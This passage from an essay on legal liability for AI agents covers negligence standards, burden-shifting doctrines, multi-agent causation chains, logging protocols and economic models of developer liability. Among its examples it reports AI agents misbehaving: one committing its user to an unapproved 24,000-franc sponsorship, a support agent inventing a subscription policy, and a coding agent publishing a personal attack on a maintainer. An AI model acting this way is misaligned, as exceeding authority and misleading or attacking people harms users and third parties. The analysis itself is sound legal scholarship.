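To decide whether the developer was at fault, a court would examine its testing and its decision to release the agent. Ramakrishnan points out that a court can do this without decoding the AI model, just as it can judge a careless driver without neuroscience. In cases about car design, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the car's accident record.

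Here are three possible findings about the corrupted inventory.

| What the investigation finds | Agent's act | First wholesaler | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made up a format, and the developer had never tested it on orders to other companies' agents | Careless | Careful | Careless |
| The agent followed a format guide that the first wholesaler had supplied and never updated | Reasonable | Careless | Careful |
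| The agent made up a format once in a million orders, despite thorough testing and sensible supervision | Careless | Careful | Careful |

In the last row, the second wholesaler bears its own loss under a rule that judges human conduct, but the first wholesaler must pay if the rule treats the agent's act as the operator's fault, as maritime law can do with a ship. The choice between judging human conduct and judging the agent's act therefore partly decides who bears the residual loss.

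The middle row shows the opposite problem. If only the agent's act counted, the first wholesaler would escape liability because its own neglect had misled the agent. Ramakrishnan describes a model that relies on a database its developer attached and wrongly tells a user that a mushroom is edible. To decide whether the model was negligent, a court would have to ask whether it should have distrusted its own developer. He thinks it would be absurd if the answer excused a developer that had carelessly supplied a bad database, and he is surely right. A rule that counts the agent's act should also count the carelessness of the people behind the agent.

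A court would have to ask the same questions about the inventory agent, which overwrote good records because of an order it could not read. Its operator and developer might be more at fault than the other agent's.

### What is the agent's conduct compared with?

One possible standard is to compare the agent with a careful human doing the same job. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) describes this standard for highly automated cars. The manufacturers or programmers would be liable if the car performed worse than a human taking due care in the same conditions. A careful purchasing clerk would probably have noticed that the supplier's order form looked nothing like the batch.

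Judging an agent by the standard used for people can be too strict or too lenient, because agents and people are good at different things. An agent might process ten thousand orders without a typing error and then misread one that any clerk would understand. Judged on that order alone, the agent was careless, though it may do less damage over a year than the clerk it replaced. The human standard would be too lenient if it excused an agent for not comparing every incoming order with the last five years of orders, which no clerk could do but an agent could do in seconds.

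Another approach is to compare overall records. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all the people and AI systems doing the task. This standard automatically becomes stricter as safer agents take on more of the work. Suppose that human clerks cause $10 of damage per thousand orders and agents cause $5. If clerks handle 80% of orders, the average is $9, so an agent that causes $8 is reasonable. Once agents handle 80%, the average falls to $6 and the same agent is unreasonable.

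But an average shows only what companies do, which may be less than they should do. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes a 1932 American case in which a court held a tugboat owner liable for having no working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly sailed without one. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. Similarly, if no purchasing agent checks its formats and a check costs almost nothing, all their operators may be careless.

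Ramakrishnan has two further objections to statistical comparisons. First, if nearly every doctor uses the same diagnostic model, comparing its error rate with theirs amounts to comparing it with itself. Second, a general-purpose agent has no obvious group of peers. When a household assistant burns down a house, he sees no principled way for a court to decide whether to compare it with other household assistants, with every agent built on the same model, or with agents that have the same computing budget. This second problem seems smaller for a delivery robot, which does one job that many other robots also do.

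### The Reasonable Agent standard

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) avoids these comparisons by asking whether the developer built in certain safeguards. One of its examples, from *The New York Times*, resembles the purchasing agent. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay that, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid almost 4,000 euros to attend.

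Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard has four requirements:

- **Checking constraints.** Before a high-risk act, the agent must describe what it plans to do and get the user's confirmation. A spending cap or a confirmation screen would have stopped the sponsorship.
- **Openness about uncertainty.** When someone may rely on the agent's advice, it must give its sources and indicate how confident it is.
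- **Checks while running.** The agent must regularly check that it is still pursuing the user's goal. Depending on the task, this might include verifying facts before publishing them.
- **Keeping logs.** The company that controls the recording must keep tamper-evident records of instructions, actions, approvals and permissions.

A judge can check whether an agent had a confirmation screen without knowing anything about machine learning, which is the standard's main attraction. Developers would also have fairly clear advance notice of what the law requires.

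The first requirement is hard to apply to trade between agents. Yao counts an act as high-risk if it is irreversible, financially material, legally consequential or affects a third party. Every order the purchasing agent places affects a third party and has legal consequences. If a person had to confirm each one, there would be little point in having the agent, and the person would soon approve everything without reading it. Yao's scheme lets a user knowingly relax the controls, but the user may then bear more of the fault. For routine purchases, a limit on order size and a list of acceptable formats would make more sense than constant confirmation.

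The standard also mostly protects an agent's user from surprises, but the Davos organisers had an interest in knowing whether the agent could commit to a sponsorship, just as the second wholesaler had one in receiving readable orders. A standard for harm between operators would need a fifth requirement about what an agent must do before it changes somebody else's systems.

### Negligence at the design stage

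Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, works out how negligence rules could apply to self-driving cars. A human driver decides how careful to be from moment to moment, whereas a company fixes an algorithm's responses in advance. A court therefore has to ask how many kinds of situation the company prepared the algorithm for, since it makes little sense to ask whether the algorithm took care at a given moment.

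In Talley's model, the company pays *c*(*γ*) to prepare the car for a share *γ* of possible situations. In those situations the car avoids accidents completely. In the others it behaves erratically and contributes nothing to safety, so only the human it meets can prevent harm. If *K* is the cost of one such encounter, including the human's care and the expected loss, the company should choose *γ* to minimise

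*c*(*γ*) + (1 − *γ*)*K*

The sum is smallest when *c*′(*γ*) = *K*, so the company should keep preparing the car for more situations until further preparation would cost as much as it saves.

The human's standard of care changes too. Suppose the second wholesaler has a human clerk instead of an inventory agent, and an accident still costs $10,000. When the buyer is a careful human, a basic check by the clerk costs $300 and cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 6%. A second check would cost another $200 and cut the chance only to 5%, so it isn't worthwhile.

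If the buyer uses an agent that can handle the order, there is no risk and even the basic check is a waste. But if the order is beyond the agent's abilities, the basic check cuts the risk from 15% to 10%, and the second check might cut it to 7%. Both checks are then worthwhile, so the clerk should be more careful than with a human buyer. Talley finds that this extra care is often efficient outside the algorithm's range, because the other party has to make up for what the algorithm can't handle.

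Plain strict liability fails, as it does between humans, because the clerk stops checking. Negligence applied to the design can work, and so can strict liability with a contributory negligence defence, but Talley finds that both may need larger damages. Suppose it would cost $1,000 to prepare the agent for an unusual order it is about to meet. The preparation is worthwhile, because without it the clerk's checks cost $500 and the expected loss is $700, a total of $1,200. But if the buyer skips the preparation and the clerk checks carefully, the buyer expects to pay only $700 in damages, so it would rather be negligent. Raising the damages from $10,000 to about $17,100 would bring the buyer's expected bill to $1,200, but few courts would willingly award that much for a $10,000 loss.

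The clerk also needs to know who or what placed an order. If the clerk cannot tell whether an order is within the agent's range, the clerk has to apply the same level of care to every order from an agent. If the clerk cannot tell agents from people, the efficient level of care changes in dealings with people as well. That is a good reason to require agents to identify themselves.

Talley's reasoning suggests that shared weaknesses should raise the standard, although Talley does not model two automated sides. Suppose each wholesaler's agent misreads 10% of unusual orders, and records are lost only if both misread the same one. Records are then lost with 1% of unusual orders if the agents' mistakes are unrelated, but with 10% if both agents use the same underlying model and fail on exactly the same orders. Teaching the purchasing agent to handle one more kind of order prevents ten times as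 many accidents when the agents share their mistakes as when their mistakes are unrelated, so a careful operator should probably do more testing.

### When the behaviour is evidence of negligence

A victim may be unable to find out how a developer tested its model. American courts have an old doctrine for similar situations, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident. *Law Proofing the Future* notes that it proved useful in the litigation over Toyotas that suddenly accelerated. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2020) challenges the common view that the existing law of negligence and design defects will not work for robots.

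Res ipsa loquitur lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself. One version of the doctrine requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm, which is hard to show against a developer whose customer was running the agent. Under a newer version, the court asks whether such accidents ordinarily happen because people in the defendant's position were negligent.

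Ramakrishnan would build on the newer version with a "malfunction doctrine" for AI models. If a model behaved in a plainly flawed way, the victim's case against the developer would go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. He defines a malfunction as either conduct that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a human did it, or a breach of a clear safety expectation. Both definitions closely follow the wider duties of care he proposes for developers.

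The break-in at Hugging Face fits the first definition, and the gym assistant's behaviour arguably fits the second. In the corrupted inventory case, the inventory agent may have malfunctioned more clearly, since companies expect such software not to erase good records. The doctrine might then help the second wholesaler more against its own supplier than against its rival.

The mild version of the doctrine allows the jury to infer negligence but doesn't require it to. Under a stronger version, which Ramakrishnan also considers, the developer loses unless it proves that it was careful. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the victim can lose under the mild version but must win under the stronger one.

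Either version would help victims who cannot find an expert. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent specialists used to work at the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models.

He admits that the doctrine moves negligence closer to strict liability. Victims who can win without investigating may uncover less about how companies behave, and bad publicity can deter a company more than damages do. He replies that it is unfair to make someone with a strong claim pay for an investigation for the public's benefit. Victims still have a reason to investigate, since proof of serious misconduct can increase the damages. In an early case over a teenager's suicide, the family alleged that OpenAI had rushed out a chatbot despite objections from its own safety researchers.

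Gabison and Xian make the related criticism that negligence becomes strict liability in practice if a system is so opaque that courts always infer carelessness from harm. This is less serious if careful developers can win by producing their test records. The problem could be worse between operators. If courts automatically blamed both robot operators for every odd collision, each would pay for the other's damage. If their losses were equal, the payments would cancel out, and each operator would have the same weak incentive to take care as under no liability. Inferring carelessness from harm seems safer in claims against developers, or in claims by bystanders if they must prove fault.

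### How juries divide fault

A small difference in fault can determine whether a claimant recovers anything. In most American states, Talley explains, a claimant who is more than roughly 50% at fault recovers nothing. A wholesaler that lost $40,000 and was 49% at fault would receive $20,400. If it were 60% at fault, it would receive nothing, whereas a purely proportional rule would give it $16,000.

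*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) studies whether mock jurors adjust the percentages of fault they assign when crossing a threshold would bar the victim's claim. One of its scenarios involves lost data. It cites earlier research by Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states where doing so would bar the claim. Juries may sometimes first decide who should be paid and then choose percentages to fit.

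A person's involvement can also affect the finding of fault. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants tended to blame a human more than an AI system for the same decision. If an employee of the first wholesaler had glanced at the bad orders and approved them, a jury might therefore blame that wholesaler more than one that let its agent run alone, which would discourage supervision that the law should promote.

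### A loss that passes through five agents

Even a clear standard of care may not identify who caused a loss. Suppose five companies' agents exchange data about products:

1. A manufacturer's agent publishes a stock list, leaving the quantity blank for 900 products that nobody has counted yet.
2. A distributor's agent copies the list into a format that doesn't allow blanks, so it enters zero.
3. A forecasting company's agent sees the zeros and marks the products as discontinued.
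4. A catalogue service's agent tells its subscribers to remove discontinued products.
5. A retailer's agent removes them, along with their sales records.

The first four agents have all done what their specifications require. Rebuilding the records costs the retailer $60,000, and its own precautions were reasonable.

The retailer must first show that somebody was careless. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* notes that harm can occur even when every component operates within its specification, which makes claims about defective products difficult. However, somebody may have been careless in writing the specification. Turning "unknown" into "zero" is a poor choice, and a court could hold the distributor responsible for it.

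Next, the retailer must show that it would have kept its records but for the defendant's conduct. Removing any one of the four steps would have saved the records, so all four companies meet this test. There can also be cases where no company meets it. If a second forecasting company had independently marked the same products as discontinued, the loss would have happened even if one of the two companies had not sent its message.

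The legal test is harder to meet when the retailer has to show that the careless part of somebody's conduct caused the loss. If the distributor should have tested its agent on lists with blanks, for example, the retailer must show that this testing would have revealed the problem and that the distributor would have fixed it in time.

The harm must also be a foreseeable result. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* argues that when a failure spreads through well-behaved agents, it has no cause close enough to satisfy tort law. That seems too pessimistic here, because a company that sends out instructions to remove products can easily foresee that somebody will lose data. The argument is more convincing for the manufacturer, which only left some boxes blank. Courts could ask whether harm of this general kind was foreseeable, but Yao objects that this wouldn't tell them how to divide the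 fault.

Fault is even harder to assign on platforms where an agent picks up strategies from thousands of other agents, a case *Operational Agency* (2026) considers. If such an agent causes harm, there may be no operator whose choices explain it.

### Presumptions, shares and missing records

Courts have often relaxed the rules of proof when victims would otherwise have no chance of proving their case. If a company failed to give a warning, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded it. Ramakrishnan also describes a ruling by the American judge Guido Calabresi that a jury may infer that a negligent act caused an accident if the act was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely. In another case, a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor last seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. The court awarded full damages, although nobody could show that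 a search would have saved him.

Calabresi's rule would help the retailer against the distributor, since lost data is the expected result of replacing blanks with zeros. But the rule only creates a presumption about causation, so the retailer would first have to show that somebody was careless.

Dividing the loss avoids having to choose one culprit. Courts could try to measure each company's contribution, but Gabison and Xian note that courts dislike doing this because it is complicated. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) similarly notes that tracing an outcome to earlier actions is technically hard even for one agent. Every step in this chain was necessary, so it is natural to charge each of the four companies $15,000. Shipping law also divides the loss equally when a court cannot measure fault.

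Equal shares would weaken the incentive to fix the problem. Suppose the distributor could add an "unknown" code for $200 a year, cutting the yearly chance of the loss by one percentage point and saving $600 a year in expected losses. The distributor would add the code if it had to pay the whole loss, but not if it had to pay only a quarter, because its share of the savings would be $150. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests looking at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to pay for it.

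Alternatively, the retailer could collect the full $60,000 from any of the four. Gabison and Xian say that courts use this rule, called joint and several liability, when they can't separate the causes. It protects the retailer if one company can't pay, but it may be harsh on a manufacturer that merely left some boxes blank. *Distributional AGI Safety* points to corporate law, which holds a firm liable as a unit. That could work for agents on one platform whose operators have agreed to it, but these companies may never have heard of each other.

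Yao suggests a different approach for cases where the company that controls an agent's logs has not kept proper ones. A court could assume that the missing logs would have counted against the company, or make the company prove that it was not responsible. Shifting the burden of proof in this way has some precedent. Ramakrishnan cites a 1970 California case about a father and son who had drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard. A lifeguard might have saved them and would also have been a witness. The court shifted the burden partly because it was so hard for the plaintiffs to prove what had happened.

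The table assumes that the forecasting company alone kept no logs, and that a court applying the presumption has found the distributor careless.

| Rule | Who bears the $60,000 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence, with no proof of carelessness or causation | The retailer |
| Presumed causation | The distributor |
| Equal shares | Four companies, $15,000 each |
| Liability for missing records | The forecasting company |

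The forecasting company could have protected itself by keeping records, probably at little cost, which makes the last result less unfair even if its agent did nothing wrong. The rule also reverses the incentive in shipping law, where poor records can help the owner of a faulty autonomous ship. But all four companies may have excellent logs showing that their agents followed their specifications. The law would then still need a rule for who pays, which might reasonably depend on whether the victim was running an agent.

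### Identity, authority and records

A court needs to know whose agent acted, what its operator had authorised, and what the agents sent each other. Digital signatures can help establish all three, because they let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since.

Suppose the purchasing agent signs each order and the inventory agent returns a signed receipt that identifies the exact message. If the wholesalers disagree about whether the order was garbled when it left or misread when it arrived, a court can check the message. Linking each log entry mathematically to the one before it makes later deletions detectable. A signed record of the purchasing agent's permissions would show whether the operator had limited the size or format of its orders.

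The main protocols provide only part of this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Its June 2025 version requires OAuth 2.1, a standard way to give a program limited access to an account. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that developers apply OAuth 2.1 inconsistently. Such controls can show that a program had permission to use an account, but not that its operator wanted a $31,000 sponsorship.

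Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to help agents find each other and delegate work. Each agent has a public "Agent Card" listing its abilities and how other agents should authenticate themselves. Other agents trust these cards, so an impostor could use a similar name to deceive them. Neither MCP nor A2A specifies records of origin reliable enough for an audit. A company can add its own signed logs, but it can't assume the other company has done the same.

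Governments have started to address the gap. In January 2026, Singapore published a governance framework for agents that recognises the risk of errors spreading between them. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has made agent identity and authentication a research priority. The 2026 version of *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes the institute's paper on agent identity and authorisation as still out for consultation and its security controls for multi-agent systems as unfinished.

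According to Yao, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code may require approval before it edits files, runs commands or contacts a network. OpenAI's Codex restricts network access and has its own approval rules. These controls address technical risks, but it is less clear that they address legal ones, such as signing a contract or damaging a stranger's data. For example, a record that somebody approved a network request would not show whether that person understood the order it contained.

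Agents that run for long periods may leave less orderly evidence. Yao discusses a coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The evidence in that case would probably be scattered across settings files, scheduled tasks, drafts, public comments and platform logs. A court might be able to reconstruct what happened, but nobody would pay for that work over a $300 mistake.

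Companies also have too little reason to improve their records voluntarily, because each pays the full cost of its own logs while much of the benefit goes to others who want to trace a failure. Liability for missing records would give each company its own reason to pay for good logs. Yao places the duty to keep records on the developer or deployer that controls the recording, so the man with the gym assistant would not be at fault for his software's failure to keep a log.

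## How liability reaches developers and changes what they spend on safety

One wholesaler's purchasing agent can corrupt another wholesaler's stock records even when both wholesalers take proper care. Negligence law then leaves the loss with the second wholesaler, which seems tolerable between the two, since neither did anything wrong. But the agent's developer might have prevented the accident by training the agent on more kinds of order form or testing it for longer. The developer pays nothing unless a court finds that it was careless.

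In the example with two operators, the pair still expected to lose $600 a month even when both were careful. If 1,000 such pairs run similar agents, they lose $600,000 a month in total. A research programme that cost the developer $200,000 a month and halved the risk would save the operators $300,000 a month, but the developer would receive none of that saving unless it could charge more for a safer agent.

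Customers put some pressure on developers because they can leave. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes an AI support agent at Cursor, which sells a coding assistant. In April 2025 the agent told users that each subscription covered only one device, a policy it had invented. Many users cancelled, and the company apologised, gave refunds and promised to label replies written by AI. The second wholesaler cannot apply this pressure because it never bought the purchasing agent. The first wholesaler did buy it, but has little reason to pay extra for an agent that is safer for its rivals, because a careful operator owes nothing under negligence.

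### Making the developer pay for the residual loss

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose manufacturer residual liability. Under this rule, operators and victims pay for accidents caused by their own carelessness, and the manufacturer, which for a software agent is the developer, pays when neither was careless.

| | Victim careful | Victim careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator careful** | Manufacturer pays | Victim bears the loss |
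| **Operator careless** | Operator pays | Depends on the negligence rule |

The victim does not have to prove a defect, which is the main difference from product liability. If the purchasing agent makes up a format once in a million orders, despite thorough testing and sensible supervision, its developer still pays for the harm. The rule applies only when the robot's own decisions cause the harm. If a delivery robot's brakes fail, Guerra and colleagues leave the accident to ordinary law, because the same brakes could have failed under a human driver.

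Both operators still have a reason to take care, since a careless operator dealing with a careful one bears the whole loss. The table gives each party's expected cost when both operators are careful, before the developer changes its prices. It uses the figures from the wholesalers' example, in hundreds of dollars a month, and leaves out the developer of the seller's agent for now.

| Rule | Buyer | Seller | Buyer's developer |
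|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Strict liability with contributory negligence defence | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Manufacturer residual liability | 3 | 3 | 6 |

To work out how much the manufacturer should spend on research, Guerra and colleagues use five variables:

- *x* is how much care the operator takes each time it uses the robot, and *w* is how much it uses the robot.
- *y* and *z* are the victim's care and activity level.
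- *r* is the manufacturer's spending on the robot, including safety research.

An accident costs *L*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) falls as either side takes more care. The total cost to everyone is

(*wz*/*r*)*p*(*x*, *y*)*L* + *wx* + *zy* + *r*

The first term is the expected loss. It rises with both parties' activity levels, because an accident can happen only when both are present, and it falls as the manufacturer does more research. Care costs money every time someone uses the robot, but the manufacturer pays for research, *r*, only once because it can reuse a safer design.

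One more dollar of research lowers the expected loss by (*wz*/*r*²)*pL*. The manufacturer should therefore keep spending until

(*wz*/*r*²)*pL* = 1

When everyone else is careful, a manufacturer under this rule pays *r* for research and (*wz*/*r*)*pL* in damages. No other part of the total cost depends on research, so the research spending that minimizes the manufacturer's costs also minimizes the total cost.

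Suppose *wzpL* is 100, with money in millions of dollars. If the developer spends 5 on research, it expects to pay 20 in damages, for a total of 25. If it spends 10, it expects to pay 10, for a total of 20. If it spends 20, it expects to pay 5, for a total of 25 again. The best budget is 10, as the condition predicts. If operators and victims each became twice as active, accidents would be four times as common at any level of research, and the best budget would double to 20.

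Nobody knows whether safety research on agents yields returns at anything like this rate. That uncertainty is part of the case for residual liability. A court applying negligence to the developer would have to decide how far the technology should have advanced by now, which Guerra and colleagues think courts cannot do well. Under residual liability, the developer makes that judgment with better information and pays damages if it is wrong.

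The rule also changes what customers buy. A developer that spends 10 on research and 10 on damages has to collect 20 from its customers, while a rival that spends 5 on research and 20 on damages has to collect 25. The safer agent is therefore cheaper, and a wholesaler that knows nothing about agent safety will choose it on price. This assumes that the rival actually pays its damages.

Under this rule, a careful victim gets paid whether or not it can prove that the operator was careless, so it has less reason to investigate. The developer gains a strong reason to do so, since it escapes liability if it can show that somebody else was at fault. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to build recorders into their robots, which would help fill the gaps in logs that make fault so hard to establish. But a developer may record its customers' mistakes more thoroughly than its own. It may also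 write instructions that no operator could follow in practice, such as to read every order before the agent sends it, and then argue that ignoring them was careless. Courts would therefore have to decide for themselves what care an operator owes.

### Charging for use

If the developer pays for every accident between careful parties, neither operator has to consider them when deciding how much to run its agent. As under negligence, the buyer will trade for another month that is worth 7 to it and costs 3 in care, even though the month also adds 6 to expected losses. Guerra and colleagues prove that unless some price connects the parties, both operators and victims will be too active.

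Their remedy is a fee for each unit of use, equal to the damages that the use adds:

*τ* = (*z*/*r*)*pL*

In the example the fee is 6 a month, so the buyer faces a cost of 9 and drops the month worth 7. Developers would have good reason to charge such a fee, because without it they would lose money on their heaviest users.

The main argument for placing the residual loss on developers rather than operators is that buyers cannot easily tell how safe an agent is. An operator that had to pay for the loss would run its agent the right amount, but would put little pressure on the developer to make it safer. A developer can measure use fairly easily and pass the cost on to operators. It can also move customers off old versions, for example by leasing agents or upgrading them for free.

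Many AI developers already charge by how much text their models process, so they could meter use more easily than a lawnmower maker could. But the amount of text is a poor measure of danger. An agent that summarises long reports may process far more text than one that edits a trading partner's stock records. A sensible fee would depend on what the operator lets the agent do. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download usually cannot meter its use at all, so it would have to bear the cost itself or stop releasing models that way.

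A victim who buys nothing from the developer does not pay the fee. The second wholesaler can therefore take more automated orders, confident that somebody else's developer will pay when one goes wrong. Guerra and colleagues accept this because they expect victims' activity to matter less than research and operators' activity. That seems right for the pedestrian but less obviously right for a wholesaler that profits from every order.

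### One developer or two

Guerra and colleagues assume that the operator has some control over the robot. In a note, they add that if the operator has none, the operator's care no longer matters, and the rule becomes strict liability for the manufacturer with a contributory negligence defence against the victim. If the victim also uses a fully automated robot, the victim's care no longer matters either, and only strict liability for manufacturers remains.

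But that doesn't settle which manufacturer pays. Suppose the two delivery robots from the earlier example, whose operators each lose 50 in a collision, now run without any supervision, so the only care left is the developers' research. Suppose also that improving a robot costs 3 a month and lowers the risk by as much as an operator's care did before.

If one developer makes both robots, it pays the full 100 for every collision. Its total cost is lowest, at 12, if it improves both robots. The total may be even lower if the robots share a model, since a single fix could improve both for 3. The court does not have to work out which robot turned the wrong way, because the same company pays in either case.

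With two developers, each paying for the damage to the other side's robot, the bilateral care problem returns one level up.

| Which robots are improved | Cost to grocer's developer | Cost to pharmacy's developer | Cost to a single developer of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Only the grocer's | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Only the pharmacy's | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Each developer saves money by leaving its robot alone, whatever the other does. So neither improves its robot, and the total is 15.

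Real markets will fall between these cases. Suppose a developer supplies 60% of all robots, robots meet at random and losses are equal. When one of its robots collides with another, the developer has a 60% chance of paying for both sides' losses and a 40% chance of paying for only one side's. On average, it therefore bears 80% of the loss that a safer robot would prevent. A developer with 10% of the market bears 55%. Strict liability thus gives large developers better incentives than small ones. This is a weak argument for monopoly, particularly since agents built on one model may share blind spots, but the largest developer would at least pay for those shared failures.

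A single developer that supplies both operators could also get each to run its agent the right amount, which no payment between the operators can do. The developer can charge each operator for the full loss that operator's use adds. It would then collect twice what it pays in damages, and competition should force it to return the difference through a lower base price.

In these results, "the developer" is one company. But the two wholesalers might buy their agents from different firms that both built on the same model. The model's maker should face the full loss if the mistake lay in the model, but a firm is better placed to fix a mistake in how it set up its agent. Guerra and colleagues do not analyze how liability is divided within the manufacturer's side. Contracts between the model's maker and the firms could settle much of that division.

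When the developers really are separate, a fault rule could restore the incentive, as it does between operators. A developer whose agent fell below a proper standard of safety would pay for both sides' losses. But courts would again have to decide how safe an agent ought to be.

### Paying the state

Shavell (2019; journal version 2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, identified the two-developer problem in traffic and proposed a different solution. In his example, two autonomous cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the accident costs society $50,000.

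Many scholars want the manufacturers to be strictly liable. Each would then pay $25,000 to the owner of the other car and recover the money from its own customers through a mileage fee. As with the two robot operators, the payments cancel out, and the accident costs each owner $25,000 on average, the same as with no liability. Shavell concludes that strict liability for manufacturers would leave accident risks roughly unchanged.

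He imagines a buyer who could spend an extra $1,000 on a safer car. It would prevent 0.025 accidents on average, saving society $1,250. The buyer would save only $625, and so would not buy it.

Shavell would make each manufacturer pay its $25,000 to the state. The owners would get no compensation, so each would bear $25,000 of damage to their own car and another $25,000 through the mileage fee. The buyer would then choose the safer car because it would save them $1,250. Owners would also drive the right number of miles. In his model, a fault rule for manufacturers would make cars safe enough, but owners would drive too much.

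The proof assumes that every vehicle is autonomous, every accident involves two vehicles and harms them equally, manufacturers compete, and buyers know how safe each car is. The last assumption is much less plausible for agents, which often surprise their own developers. The proof also assumes that the owners are strangers who decide separately. Shavell notes that if they decided together, paying twice for each accident would make them too cautious.

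A developer that makes both robots comes close to deciding for both. Under Shavell's rule, it would pay the state 100 for a collision. Its customers would also bear the 100 in losses, so they would pay less for their robots. Suppose a precaution costs 3 and cuts the chance of a collision by two percentage points. It prevents only 2 in losses, but the developer would adopt it because it would save the developer and its customers 4. Payments to the state should therefore apply only when the two agents come from different developers.

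In *Double Liability for Autonomous Verhicles?*, Wagner considers the proposal so outlandish that legislators are very unlikely to adopt it. He traces the idea to a "double liability rule" that Finsinger and Pauly suggested in 1990, and notes that if they are right, legal systems have been developing in the wrong direction for more than two thousand years. He leaves open whether the theory is sound.

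The practical difficulties look worse for software than for cars. Guerra and colleagues object that victims who receive nothing have no reason to sue. Both operators would even have a reason to keep quiet, since reporting an accident would bring them nothing and cost their developers money. Police and insurers may hear about a car crash anyway, but people outside the two wholesalers may never learn about a corrupted stock list.

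A smaller payment on top of compensation would avoid part of this problem. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) suggests that when an autonomous car injures someone, the manufacturer should compensate the victim and the car's user should make a separate payment to a third party, such as the state. The victim would still have a reason to report the accident, because reporting it could bring compensation.

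### Does strict liability lead to more research?

De Chiara and colleagues also compare how much a manufacturer invests under different rules. In their model, one company sells autonomous cars and many sell ordinary ones. Drivers differ in how burdensome they find careful driving. Buying an autonomous car saves them that effort and passes liability to the manufacturer. The victims are other people, who at first can do nothing to protect themselves. The manufacturer may discover an investment that would make its own precautions cheaper, but courts cannot tell whether it has passed up such an investment.

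Under negligence, the manufacturer always invests too little. Suppose an improvement costs $50 million, saves the manufacturer $40 million in precautions and prevents $20 million in accident losses. The improvement is worth making because its benefits total $60 million. But a manufacturer that already meets the legal standard does not pay for accidents, so it counts only the $40 million and declines to invest. If human drivers and the manufacturer are both strictly liable, the manufacturer counts the full $60 million and invests.

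In their model, strict liability fails only when the improvement would let the company sell to drivers who don't much mind driving carefully. To sell to them, the company would have to cut its price for everyone, which makes the investment less attractive.

If drivers are liable only for carelessness but manufacturers are strictly liable, fewer people buy autonomous cars. A careful driver already escapes liability, so an autonomous car saves them only the effort of driving, while its price has to cover the damages the manufacturer will pay. The same could happen with agents. A wholesaler that employs human clerks and supervises them well might have lower liability costs than one that buys an agent, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes.

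Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, reach a less favourable conclusion about strict liability. They also study a single manufacturer and victims who cannot protect themselves. In some conditions their robot acts autonomously and the manufacturer is liable for accidents. In others a human takes over and the user is liable. Research increases the share of time that the robot can act autonomously.

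In the model, courts know the right standard of care, so every combination of strict liability and negligence for the manufacturer and users leads to the right precautions in each mode. The combinations differ in how many robots the manufacturer sells and how much research it does, and none is always best. Holding the manufacturer strictly liable lowers both sales and research compared with negligence, whichever rule applies to users.

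For example, suppose accidents would cost $1,000 a year if a robot were always under human control and $400 if it were always autonomous. Research that shifts another 10% of its time into autonomous mode prevents $60 of losses. But a manufacturer that is strictly liable for accidents in autonomous mode pays an extra $40 in damages. If users are liable only for carelessness, they were not paying the $100 that accidents in that time would have cost under human control, so they will not pay more for the robot because of the research. The research therefore leaves the manufacturer worse off, even though it reduces accident losses.

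Langlais and Li find that the manufacturer does the right amount of research if it and its users are both strictly liable, a regulator sets the number of robots at the best level, and the manufacturer can charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay. No government is likely to arrange all of that. A monopolist in their model can also do too much research.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each model takes safety spending to do.

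| Work | Sellers | What safety spending does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerra and colleagues | Compete | Makes accidents rarer | Residual liability leads to the right research |
| Shavell | Compete | Makes collisions between two vehicles rarer | Strict liability to victims is no better than no liability |
| De Chiara and colleagues | One seller of autonomous cars | Makes the seller's precautions cheaper | Strict liability does better than negligence |
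| Langlais and Li | One seller | Lets the robot act autonomously more often | Strict liability for the seller reduces research |

Agent developers do all of these kinds of research. Training the purchasing agent not to garble orders it already handles resembles the research in the first two rows, and liability for the residual loss should encourage it. Extending the agent to orders that a clerk now handles resembles the research in the last row. Strict liability would discourage that work even when the agent was safer than the clerk, though a legislature that mostly fears premature autonomy may accept this.

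De Chiara and colleagues add that their result weakens when victims can also take precautions, because full compensation gives victims less reason to do so. They recommend strict liability while the technology is developing and negligence once it has matured. This advice is sensible for the pedestrian and the robots. For the two wholesalers, residual liability has an advantage over plain strict liability even while the technology is developing, because a wholesaler that skips its checks loses its claim.

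### Testing and disclosure

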